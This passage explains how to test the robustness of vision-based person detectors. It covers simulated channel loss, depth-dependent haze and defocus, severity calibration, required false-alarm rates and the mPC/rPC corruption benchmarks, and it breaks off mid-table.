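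If a test combines noise and blur, their order affects how much noise remains. Blurring a noisy image with a kernel that averages 25 pixels equally cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth. In a camera, optical blur happens before the light reaches the sensor, so applying blur before noise is more realistic.

### Lost colour channels and lost frames

To simulate the loss of a colour channel, the software multiplies each colour plane by a gain, x′ = g·x, and sets the gain of the lost plane to 0. Lowering that gain from 1 in steps gives a graded version, which resembles a white-balance fault at mild settings. None of the fifteen standard corruptions removes a colour channel.

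A plane can also freeze, keeping its values from an earlier frame. Static parts of the scene then look normal, but a walking person has a coloured fringe because one plane shows their earlier position.

Many video formats store one plane for brightness and two chroma planes for colour, rather than red, green and blue. If both chroma planes are lost and the decoder substitutes neutral values, the image turns grey. If it substitutes zeros, most of the image turns bright green, because zero in these planes represents an extreme colour rather than no colour.

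These faults can affect the same person in opposite ways. Take a red jacket against a grey road, with the usual formula for brightness, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B:

| Image | Jacket (R, G, B) | Road (R, G, B) | Jacket brightness | Road brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200, 40, 40 | 90, 90, 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Red plane zeroed | 0, 40, 40 | 0, 90, 90 | 28 | 63 |
| Chroma lost, neutral values | 88, 88, 88 | 90, 90, 90 | 88 | 90 |

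The jacket is still clearly darker than the road when the red plane is removed, but it almost vanishes when chroma is removed, because only its colour set it apart. Testing one kind of channel loss therefore gives little information about the other.

A camera feed can also fail completely. If it goes black, the detector can't find any objects at any threshold. A frozen feed is harder to notice, because the image is still clean and the detector still draws plausible boxes. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during half a second of frozen video. A test that scores single images will miss this fault unless it compares the boxes with the objects' current positions.

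Camera-failure sets come closer to these faults than the standard set does. The broadest catalogue is in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which brings together 59 operators: 19 in the ImageNet-C style, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 camera or system failures based on work by Liu and colleagues (2024). The camera failures include damage to colour-space conversion and white balance, a broken sensor, memory errors and faults in the cable harness. Some of these may distort or remove colour, but none is named as channel loss. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) lists mixed-up colour channels, transmission errors and a blocked sensor among the negative tests of WildDash, a benchmark of road scenes. Mixing up channels keeps all the colour data but puts it in the wrong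 channels, so it isn't channel loss. A tester who needs a zeroed or frozen channel will probably have to write the operator, though zeroing one takes only a line of code.

### Haze and defocus depend on distance

All the operations so far treat near and far objects alike, but haze doesn't. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, describe its two effects. Particles in the air scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera. They also reflect surrounding light into the camera, and this "airlight" grows with distance. The usual model combines the two:

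$$I=J\,t+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

J is the object's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the airlight, and I is the colour the camera records. The transmission t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera directly, and t falls with the distance d at a rate set by the scattering coefficient β.

For β = 0.02 per metre and an object 100 metres away, t = e⁻² = 0.135, so 13.5% of the direct light is left. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a grey level of 50, the wall behind has 150, and the airlight has 200:

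| Distance | Transmission | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 77 | 159 | 82 |
| 25 m | 0.61 | 109 | 170 | 61 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 145 | 182 | 37 |
| 100 m | 0.135 | 180 | 193 | 13.5 |

*Into the Fog* (Kirillova, 2024) relates β to visibility V by β = −ln(0.05)/V. A β of 0.003 per metre corresponds to a visibility of 1 kilometre, and 0.02 per metre to about 150 metres, which is thick fog.

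The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance. Hendrycks and Dietterich render it with the diamond-square algorithm, which draws a different random cloud pattern for each image. At 22 metres, the emergency braking distance that Feifel and colleagues estimated for 30 km/h, the fog in the table leaves 64% of the contrast. In a safety test, a uniform haze that matched this fog at 100 metres would leave 13.5% at every distance, making the detector look much worse at 22 metres than it would be in real fog of that density.

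The same problem can arise with depth-aware software if the tester doesn't supply depths. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source library for testing vision systems on degraded images, has a haze operator that takes a strength factor, a depth map and a sky colour. According to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, the default depth map is 1 everywhere and the default sky colour comes from the image's average colour. With these defaults, t is constant and A is the average colour, so the haze formula becomes I − A = t(J − A) and the operator only reduces contrast, by pulling every pixel towards the average. The documentation recommends the operator for early screening and notes that it doesn't model the full physics of the atmosphere.

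Defocus needs depth too, because a lens focuses at one distance and blurs nearer and farther objects by different amounts. For a simple lens with focal length f and aperture diameter a, focused at distance d₀, a point at distance d becomes a disc of diameter

$$c=\frac{a f}{d_0-f}\cdot\frac{|d-d_0|}{d}$$

If a fault leaves a small camera with a 6 mm lens, a 3 mm aperture and 3-micrometre pixels focused at 1 metre, an object at that distance is sharp, but a point at 2 metres blurs into a disc 3 pixels wide. The disc is 5.4 pixels wide at 10 metres and 6 at 100 metres. A single blur kernel for the whole image is therefore a fair approximation for pedestrians between 10 and 100 metres away, but not for someone right in front of the car.

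*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor et al., 2018) introduced versions of haze and defocus that use depth from stereo images. A stereo rig photographs the scene with two cameras side by side, and near objects shift more between the two pictures than far ones. The depth is fB/δ, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and δ is the shift in pixels. The software can then use the depth to compute the haze or blur width for each pixel.

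Stereo depth is least accurate at long range, where haze is thickest. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres, an object at 100 metres shifts by only 3 pixels. An error of half a pixel in either direction puts it at 86 or 120 metres, and for β = 0.02 its transmission becomes 0.18 or 0.09 instead of 0.135. Ignoring distance would still cause a much larger error. Pezzementi and colleagues also report that in some cases they could predict a detector's robustness to the depth-aware versions without any depth data, so a simple blur may sometimes be enough. *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), a blog post by co-author Philip Koopman, stresses that such image changes take little computation and still expose serious failures.

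Most datasets have no stereo pairs. Kirillova instead estimates depth with a neural network. The network's depth maps differ in scale from true distances, so Kirillova corrects them with distances measured on Google Maps. Good depth alone doesn't make the haze fully realistic. Shyam (2023), in *Data Efficient Single Image Dehazing via Adversarial Auto Augmentation*, criticises synthetic haze with one grey airlight and one fixed β, because real particles vary in size, spread unevenly and affect different wavelengths differently.

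Removing haze from real photographs would be harder still. *Dehazing*, a course text on computational photography, notes that each pixel gives three equations with four unknowns (the three clear-air colour values and the transmission), even if the airlight is known. Adding haze to a clear picture is easier because the three colour values are already known.

### Sorting corruptions by cause and effect

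Defocus, camera movement and smoothing by the camera's software can all make an image look blurred, but they arise at different stages and get worse for different reasons. A detector that works on images with Gaussian blur may still fail on motion blur that looks about as strong. Becker and colleagues therefore label each operator by cause and effect. The cause is the stage where the fault mainly arises (the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, or data transfer through the system). The effect is what the fault mainly looks like, with eleven options such as noise, blur, colour and occlusion. They combine the labels into twelve groups.

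"Cause" here means only where a fault comes from. It doesn't imply that experiments have shown a particular stage to lower accuracy. Faults with mixed origins are assigned a cause by convention.

The COCO-Degradation benchmark applies the operators one at a time to the 5,000 COCO validation images. The 59 operators, at five levels each, produce about 1.5 million corrupted images. YOLOv10 is run on these images, with three other detectors as a check, and results are reported as COCO's AP relative to the clean images.

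In 2023, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania instead applied just one corruption at one level to each image. This takes far less computation, but with nineteen corruptions at five levels, 5,000 images leave only about 53 for each combination, too few for a reliable miss-rate curve.

### What does a severity level measure?

A severity level is an index into a list of settings that the programmer chose, such as five kernel widths or five noise variances. The lists for two corruptions need not match, or even have the same length. *RoboDepth* (2023), a depth estimation benchmark, has five levels for its outdoor images and four for its indoor ones, so level 4 is the strongest setting for indoor images but only the second strongest for outdoor images.

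Becker and colleagues keep each operator's own levels but measure how far each one changes the image. They compare the clean and corrupted versions with three measures and average the results over the images:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the images value by value, and a higher figure means less damage.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small windows. It is 1 for identical images.
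- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart its internal responses are. It is 0 for identical images.

PSNR is the easiest to compute by hand. It depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the two images:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

If every value is wrong by 20 grey levels, the MSE is 400 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025/400) = 22.1 decibels (dB). Losing a red plane whose values were all 120 gives an MSE of 120²/3 = 4,800, since the other two planes are intact. The PSNR is then 11.3 dB.

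Their measurements show how little the level numbers have in common:

| PSNR in dB | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality set | 50.0 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| JPEG, ImageNet-C style | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C style | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
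| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |
| Broken sensor | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

At level 3, Gaussian noise is 11 dB below JPEG compression, so its mean squared error is about twelve times as large. The two operators named Gaussian blur differ by 4.5 dB at level 3, and one of them leaves the image unchanged at level 1. The broken sensor corruption is the same at every level. Elastic distortion is strongest at the low levels, so a detector's accuracy could rise with the severity level simply because the distortion gets weaker.

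Elastic distortion also moves parts of the picture, but the benchmark doesn't move the hand-drawn boxes with them. A correct detection can then fail the overlap test because its object has shifted, so the measured loss is partly due to misplaced boxes.

Becker and colleagues' software, imdeg, can also pick the level of each operator that comes closest to a shared target strength. For a PSNR of 22 dB, it would pick level 1 for Gaussian noise, level 4 for the ImageNet-C blur and level 5 for the other Gaussian blur. However, distortions with similar PSNR can differ in difficulty. Fog and brightness are less than 1 dB apart at level 3, but fog often hides what an object is, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, while extra brightness leaves most outlines visible. Becker and colleagues say that their figures describe distortion strength and don't predict how hard the task becomes.

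Some of their figures also suggest faults in the software. Five of the 24 image-quality operators, including quantization and colour shift, have a PSNR of 50 dB at all five levels, which stands for no measurable change. JPEG compression from the same set has a PSNR of 4.9 dB at level 1, which implies a typical error of more than half the full brightness range, and ordinary compression doesn't cause errors that large. SSIM also doesn't seem to be on one scale. At level 5, the two Gaussian blurs have similar PSNR and LPIPS, but their values for one minus SSIM are 0.032 and 0.393.

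These oddities matter because Becker and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C operators generally harm detection more than image-quality operators do at the same level. Operators that do nothing would favor this conclusion, and operators that wreck the image would weaken it. The measurements are useful partly because they expose such problems, but someone should check the affected operators before relying on the comparison.

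Another approach is to vary a physical setting instead of a level. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches conditions that may affect a camera with operators and their parameters. The tester sets the number of drops and their range of sizes for water on the lens, the size of the jitter in each direction for vibration, and the altitude, aperture and exposure time for air turbulence. NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, a worked example, plots a detector's AP at an IoU of 0.5 for each haze strength in a range chosen by the tester. Results at a stated visibility or exposure time are easier to relate to actual driving than results at "level 3", as long as the operator models that quantity well.

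### Limits based on human vision

A sweep still needs an end point, since no one can expect a detector to find people in pure noise. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, propose basing the limit on human vision, so that a detector should tolerate any change that wouldn't alter what a person perceives. Their requirement specifies a formally defined transformation, a range for its parameters, and which outputs must stay the same. For added noise, all outputs should stay the same. If the image shifts sideways, the boxes should move with it but keep their sizes and classes.

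They distinguish changes that a person can't see from changes that are visible but leave objects recognisable. The second range is wider and probably more relevant to driving, since people can still recognise a pedestrian in light fog. To find either limit, a program increases the strength of the change step by step and uses an "oracle" to check at each step whether human perception is still unaffected. The oracle is an image-quality formula based on research into human vision, so they don't have to test people at every setting.

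Their example is a street photograph with added Gaussian noise, which the formula classes as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of 0.001, the YOLOv4 detector labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original. Both changes count as violations, although finding the car is an improvement. A safety test should therefore compare the detector's boxes with the ground truth as well as with its output on the original image.

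The upper limit of 0.067 on the noise variance looks much too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this variance means a standard deviation of 0.26, or 66 grey levels. That is about as strong as level 4 or 5 of the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, and almost anyone would see it. A limit meant to represent human vision needs to be checked with human observers. The noise in the YOLOv4 test is far weaker, with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels and a PSNR of about 30 dB. Its mean squared error is roughly a sixth of that at level 1 in ImageNet-C, so the standard levels may start above the point where a detector's output begins to change, though one photograph isn't enough to establish this.

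## What false-alarm rate must be accepted to keep detecting a person?

When haze lowers the score of a person's box, a tester can measure how many more false alarms must be accepted to keep detecting that person. *Putting image manipulations in context*, the 2018 paper that introduced depth-aware haze and defocus, uses such a measure. For the paper, a team at the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) of Carnegie Mellon University ran several leading person detectors of the time on the same images before and after degradation. They report cases in which performance dropped catastrophically after changes that a viewer would barely notice.

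### The required rate for one person

For a single person in a single image, the procedure is:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and note the score s of the box on the person. If several boxes fit, take the one with the highest score.
2. Set the threshold to s, the highest value at which the detector still finds this person.
3. Read off the false positives per image (FPPI) that this threshold gives over a whole test set. This is the required false-alarm rate, or required rate for short.
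4. Degrade the image, run the detector again, and repeat the steps with the new score s′.

Write F(t) for the FPPI at threshold t. The required rate is then F(s) before degradation and F(s′) after it, and the rise in orders of magnitude is

$$\log_{10}\frac{F(s')}{F(s)}$$

As an invented example, take a detector that makes these false alarms on 20,000 test images from a camera that records 7.5 images a second:

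| Threshold | False boxes | FPPI | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.001 | one every 133 seconds |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.01 | one every 13 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.1 | one every 1.3 seconds |
| 0.3 | 20,000 | 1 | 7.5 every second |

Haze lowers the detector's score for one person from 0.9 to 0.3. To keep detecting that person, the user has to lower the score threshold and accept 1 false positive per image instead of 0.001.

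A tester could not have seen this from the drop in score alone. If another detector gave nearly all its false boxes scores below 0.2, the same fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would hardly change the required false-alarm rate. Converting scores to rates also lets a tester compare detectors whose scores are spread differently between 0 and 1.

The required rates of all the people in a test set determine the whole miss-rate curve. At any permitted rate f, the detector misses exactly the people whose required rate is above f, so the miss rate is the fraction of people above f. In the earlier example with five pedestrians, the required rates on the clean images are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and, for the person who never gets a box, infinity. Two of the five are above 0.25, so the miss rate at 0.25 is 0.4, as in the table. After the blur, the required rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, infinity and infinity. Three are now above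 0.25, so the miss rate there is 0.6.

Following individual people reveals changes that a pair of curves can't show. Suppose haze raises one person's required rate from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image and lowers another's from 1 to 0.01, perhaps by hiding a confusing background. The curve doesn't change, but a vehicle that can tolerate 0.1 false positives per image no longer detects the first person.

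The measure fails at both ends of its range. When a person's box outscores every false box in the test set, the required rate is zero and the ratio is undefined. The true rate is probably low, but measuring it would take a larger test set. When the person's box disappears, the required rate is infinite. This makes a mean over people useless, though a median still works as long as the detector keeps a box on more than half of them. If software discards low-scoring boxes before the tester sees them, some people who could be detected at a lower threshold will also seem undetectable.

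### How far did the rate rise for MS-CNN?

The published figures are for MS-CNN, a 2016 detector that proposes candidate regions at several image scales. *Putting image manipulations in context* shows examples of moderate blur and haze in which the false-alarm rate required to keep detecting a person rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. MS-CNN still drew a box on the person after the degradation, so a low enough threshold would have kept the detection, but hardly any vehicle could use a threshold that low.

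These are worst cases, because the team chose the images in which MS-CNN's performance changed the most. The figures don't show how much the false-alarm rate must rise to keep detecting a typical person, or how many people require a rise this large.

Choosing images by the size of the rise also favours people who were easy to detect in the clean image. Suppose a detector never makes more than 10 false positives per image, even at its lowest threshold. A rise of five orders of magnitude is then possible only for someone whose required rate was at most 0.0001 on the clean image, and a rise of three orders only for someone at 0.01 or below. The published cases are therefore probably people whom MS-CNN had first detected with high confidence. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a high score on the clean image evidently did little to keep those people detectable in moderate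 haze.

Measuring the rise in orders of magnitude can also understate the harm to people whose required false-alarm rate was already close to the limit. With a limit of 0.1, a person whose required rate rises from 0.05 to 0.5 crosses it, though the rise is only one order of magnitude. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 is three orders of magnitude but stays within the limit. A safety report should give each person's required rate before and after corruption, along with the number of people who cross the limit.

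Missing a person in one image need not cause an accident, since the detector may find them in the next. A tractor moving at 5 miles per hour, with a camera that takes 7.5 images a second, travels only 30 centimetres between images. But haze lasts much longer than the time between images, so it is likely to lower the person's score in the following images too.

### The orchard recordings

Much of the group's work on person detection uses video from orchards. The benchmark of Pezzementi and colleagues has 76,662 labelled images with people and 19,262 without. The recordings date from 2013 to 2015 and come from an orange grove in Florida and an apple orchard in Pennsylvania. A tractor and a pickup truck each carried a stereo pair of cameras 20 centimetres apart. Eleven people appear in different clothes, weather and seasons, standing, crouching, walking or on ladders. A mannequin represents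 people who fall or lie on the ground.

It isn't certain that the 2018 test used these recordings, because Koopman summarizes the test without naming a dataset. The orchard set is the most likely candidate, because it contains the stereo pairs needed for depth-aware haze and defocus, and the same group had already tested MS-CNN on it.

The clean results show how little room some people had to get worse. Pezzementi and colleagues report these average detection rates, for permitted rates up to 0.1 false positives per image:

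| Orchard test images | MS-CNN | The group's own detector |
|---|---|---|
| All baseline images | 54.6% | 59.4% |
| Large boxes (over 3,500 pixels) | 72.7% | 69.0% |
| Small boxes (under 1,300 pixels) | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Typical poses | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Falling, lying or on a ladder | 19.1% | 41.1% |

By this average, MS-CNN missed about four in five people in unusual poses even on undegraded images. The false-alarm rate needed to detect them could rise by several orders of magnitude for only a few, so a list of the largest changes would mostly leave out people who have fallen in front of the vehicle. The baseline set also excludes anyone less than 30% visible.

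The size of a test set limits how large a rise in the false-alarm rate it can measure. The orchard test portion has 23,950 images, so the smallest rate above zero is one false box in 23,950 images, or about 0.00004. A rise of five orders of magnitude from that rate would give more than 4 false positives per image. At a rate of 0.001, the whole set contains only 24 false boxes, and these may not be independent. The images with people are consecutive video frames, so a tree stump that MS-CNN mistakes for a person for three seconds adds about 22 false boxes. Pezzementi and colleagues saw the effect of such small counts in their validation and test curves, which differed somewhat where false alarms were fewest. A starting rate of 0.001 or less is therefore a rough estimate, and so is any increase calculated by dividing by it.

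### False alarms on clean or degraded images

After degradation, the person's new score s′ sets the threshold, but the tester still has to choose which images to count false alarms on, and this choice can change the result a great deal. The caption in *Putting image manipulations in context* gives the average false-alarm rate for a threshold at the person's score, without specifying whether that average comes from clean or degraded images.

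In the invented example, the person's score fell to 0.3, and a threshold of 0.3 gives 1 false positive per clean image. Haze may also lower the scores of false boxes. If the same threshold gives only 0.05 false positives per hazy image, the required rate rises by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000. Noise could add false boxes, and at 4 false positives per noisy image, the factor would be 4,000.

The two versions are related by

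$$\frac{F_{\text{deg}}(s')}{F_{\text{clean}}(s)}=\frac{F_{\text{clean}}(s')}{F_{\text{clean}}(s)}\times\frac{F_{\text{deg}}(s')}{F_{\text{clean}}(s')}$$

The left side is the rise with false alarms from the degraded images. On the right, the first factor is the rise with false alarms from the clean images, and the last factor is the change in false alarms at a fixed threshold. In the haze example, this gives 50 = 1,000 × 0.05.

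If haze halved every score, both trade-off curves would stay the same, but the score of the person's box would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The required false-alarm rate would still be 0.001 if counted on hazy images, but it would rise to about 0.18 if counted on clean images, assuming the rate between the table's thresholds follows the same trend. If the team counted false alarms on clean images, part of the rise for MS-CNN could also come from a general drop in scores.

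False positives should be counted on clean images if the vehicle keeps one threshold in all weather, because most of them will occur on clear days. Suppose 2% of its images are hazy. With the threshold always at 0.3, it averages 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.98 false positives per image. If it could detect haze and lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 only then, the average would be 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.002, and degraded images would be the right choice. But it would need a reliable haze sensor, and changes that people can barely perceive may also be hard for a sensor to detect.

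The required rates add up to the miss-rate curve for the degraded images only if the false alarms come from those images. A tester who takes false alarms from clean images should say so and not read the results as points on the degraded curve.

### Later tests

The 2018 figures describe detectors of that time, and current detectors may not fail to the same degree. *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021), a 34-page journal article, continues the work and shares six of the paper's eight authors.

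Haze can still make newer detectors miss many people. *AegisBench* (2026) tests aerial person detection for search and rescue, including in simulated smoke and dust. At the strongest setting, the two leave almost the same contrast in the image, and their optical depths imply that each lets through about a quarter of the direct light. But the YOLOv11 detector's recall was 0.391 under one and 0.058 under the other, so the loss of contrast is evidently a poor predictor of how many people a detector will miss. The required false-alarm rates would show whether the worse haze removed the detector's boxes or only lowered their scores, which recall at a single threshold can't show.

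A tester can also reverse the procedure by fixing the definition of a failure and increasing the degradation until the detector fails. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this with simulated bad weather. It finds the lowest intensity at which a detector fails in each image and averages the results over the images. It covers four detectors, including YOLOv11s and Faster R-CNN, and seven kinds of degradation.

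The intensity at first failure is easier to relate to weather than a false-alarm rate, but it depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. Suppose detecting one person requires accepting 0.001, 0.004, 0.02, 0.3 and 2 false positives per image at five increasing levels of haze. The detector first misses the person at level 4 if the user accepts at most 0.1 false positives per image, and at level 3 if the user accepts at most 0.01. Plotting the required rate against the haze level shows both results without running the detector again.

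## What do the large corruption benchmarks measure and find?

The required false-alarm rate describes one person in one degraded image, but most published robustness results are much coarser. A benchmark runs a detector on thousands of degraded images and averages the results into one or two scores, which makes it easy to compare detectors and training methods on the same faults. Standard detectors often lose about half of their average precision (AP) on images with blur, noise or simulated weather. The benchmark scores don't measure how many people a detector would miss at an acceptable number of false alarms.

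### The Robust Detection Benchmark

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, turned three existing test sets into the Robust Detection Benchmark:

- PASCAL-C uses the 2007 test set of the PASCAL VOC challenge, which consists of everyday photographs.
- COCO-C uses the 5,000 validation images of COCO.
- Cityscapes-C uses the validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

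The benchmarks apply the fifteen standard corruptions to each image at five severities. This produces 75 degraded versions per image and 375,000 images in COCO-C alone.

Under the benchmark's rules, developers should not train a detector on the fifteen test corruptions, but they can use four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) to tune it. Michaelis and colleagues want to measure how well a detector performs on corruptions it was not trained on, because developers cannot foresee all road conditions. In earlier experiments they cite, networks trained on several distortions still did badly on a new one. A detector trained on the benchmark's snow effect might score well on that effect but fail in other snow.

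### mPC and rPC

Write P(c,s) for a detector's AP under corruption c at severity s. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average over all corruptions and severities:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15\times 5}\,\sum_{c=1}^{15}\,\sum_{s=1}^{5}P(c,s)$$

The relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the score on clean images:

$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

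mPC measures a detector's performance on degraded images, and rPC measures what share of its clean performance it keeps. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, but researchers are asked to report clean performance and rPC as well, so that readers can tell whether a detector improved on all images or only on degraded ones.

mPC gives all 75 settings the same weight. Four of the fifteen corruptions are blurs and three are noise, so blur makes up 27% of the weight and noise 20%, regardless of how often each occurs in real camera images. If a detector's AP at one setting falls from 18 to 0, its mPC drops by only 0.24 points (18/75).

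Of the three datasets, PASCAL-C calculates rPC from AP at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, while the other two use COCO's average over ten IoU levels, which also penalises loosely fitting boxes. An rPC of 60% on PASCAL-C and one of 50% on COCO-C therefore don't show that the first detector, or the first dataset, is more robust.

### What detectors lost in 2019

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 36.3 AP on clean COCO images to an mPC of 18.2, and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes, an rPC of 33%. Michaelis and colleagues link the larger loss on Cityscapes to its many small objects. This seems plausible, since blur that only softens the outline of a nearby person can make a distant one unrecognizable.

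The Cityscapes results also show that a detector can do better than another on clean images and worse on corrupted ones. Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to draw object outlines, scored 37.5 on clean images, compared with 36.4 for Faster R-CNN. Its mPC was lower, at 11.7 compared with 12.2, though this difference is small.

The COCO tests covered more designs. A detector's backbone is the part of the network that turns the image into features, and its head turns those features into boxes and classes. The last two columns of the table come from the first two, except that rPC is as published:

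| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
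| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, 64x4d | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Michaelis and colleagues found that a stronger backbone raised clean and corrupted scores by about the same number of points. They describe this as a fixed penalty, and the pattern held for every type of corruption except blur. A better head helped less on corrupted images. Moving from Faster R-CNN to Cascade R-CNN with the same backbone added 4.1 points on clean images and 1.9 on corrupted ones. They conclude that robustness depends mainly on the backbone, because a head can't recover information that the features no longer contain.

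Cascade R-CNN's larger loss may also come from looser boxes. Its extra stages were designed to make boxes fit more tightly, so part of its lead in COCO's AP on clean images probably comes from box fit. If corruption loosens the boxes, that part of the lead shrinks even when the detector finds the same objects. The published averages can't separate the two explanations.

The fixed penalty also changes how rPC should be read. If every detector loses 18 points, then

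$$\mathrm{rPC}\approx 1-\frac{18}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

and rPC rises with the clean score automatically. The formula gives 50% for a clean score of 36.3, 56% for 41.3 and 64% for 50.6, very close to the published values. Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector in the test, thus had by far the best rPC and lost as many points as the others. It also had a stronger backbone, a better head and additional training data, so its result can't show which of these helped.

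How much a corruption changed the image was a poor predictor of how much it harmed detection. On PASCAL-C, detectors tended to keep more of their AP under corruptions that changed the pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and extra brightness change the whole image but leave local structure such as edges mostly intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly harms detection.

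### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the performance loss without training on the benchmark's corruptions. They used style transfer to repaint each training photograph with the textures of a randomly chosen painting. The objects keep their shapes but lose their usual textures, so a network trained on these images has to rely less on texture, which noise and blur easily destroy.

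They trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on the stylised images alone, and on both sets combined:

| Dataset | Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | original | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| | stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| | combined | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | original | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| | stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| | combined | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
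| Cityscapes | original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| | stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| | combined | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Combined training gave the highest mPC on all three datasets. On Cityscapes, it raised mPC by 41% and lowered performance on clean images by only 0.1 points. On COCO, it raised mPC by 2.2 points but lowered clean performance by 1.7 points. The method needs no new labels because the objects stay in place.

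### When the two scores disagree

In the same table, rPC is highest for training on stylised images alone on every dataset, while mPC is highest for combined training. The rPC result is most misleading on COCO, where training on stylised images alone lowered the clean score from 36.3 to 21.5 and the corrupted score from 18.2 to 14.1. The detector's rPC still rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, because the clean score fell by a larger proportion. This is higher than Hybrid Task Cascade's 64.7%, although Hybrid Task Cascade had more than twice the AP on corrupted images.

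The two scores can also disagree about detectors that both had ordinary training. Cascade R-CNN leads RetinaNet on mPC, by 20.1 to 17.8, and trails it on rPC, by 49.7% to 50.1%. In general, detector A leads B on mPC and trails it on rPC when

$$1<\frac{\mathrm{mPC}_A}{\mathrm{mPC}_B}<\frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

Cascade R-CNN scores 12.9% higher on corrupted images and 13.5% higher on clean ones. The difference in rPC is so small that it probably shouldn't affect the choice of detector.

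mPC is the more important metric when choosing a detector for a vehicle, because the people in front of the vehicle depend on how well the detector works in bad conditions, not on how much better it works in good ones. rPC is still useful for diagnosis. If two detectors have the same mPC, the one with the lower rPC has the higher clean score and loses more to corruption, so its developers may be able to recover some of that loss.

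### What the average hides

A detector with 20 AP under all fifteen corruptions would have the same mPC as one with 21.4 AP under fourteen of them and zero under fog, since 14 × 21.4 / 15 = 20.0. The second detector would be useless in fog, but neither mPC nor rPC would show this.

Averaging over severities has the same effect. A detector with 28, 24, 20, 16 and 12 AP at the five levels of fog averages 20, and so does one with 25 at the first four levels and zero at the fifth. The second would be better for a vehicle that stops operating before the fog reaches the fifth level, but the first would be better if the vehicle has to continue.

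*WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) applied fourteen of the fifteen corruptions to two infrared datasets, leaving out glass blur because it was slow to compute. This produced LLVIP-C, made from surveillance images of pedestrians, and FLIR-C, made from images taken by a camera on the front of a car. The paper computes mPC at one severity per dataset instead of five, using level 5 for LLVIP-C and level 2 for FLIR-C, whose images were already degraded by compression.

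There are few large infrared datasets, so developers usually take a detector trained on colour photographs and continue its training on infrared images, a step called fine-tuning. WiSE-OD then combines the network from before fine-tuning with the one from after it by taking a weighted average of their parameters. On LLVIP-C, Faster R-CNN had these scores, all of them AP at an IoU of 0.5:

| Share of the fine-tuned network | Clean | mPC | Reduced contrast | Snow | Pixelation |
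|---|---|---|---|---|---|
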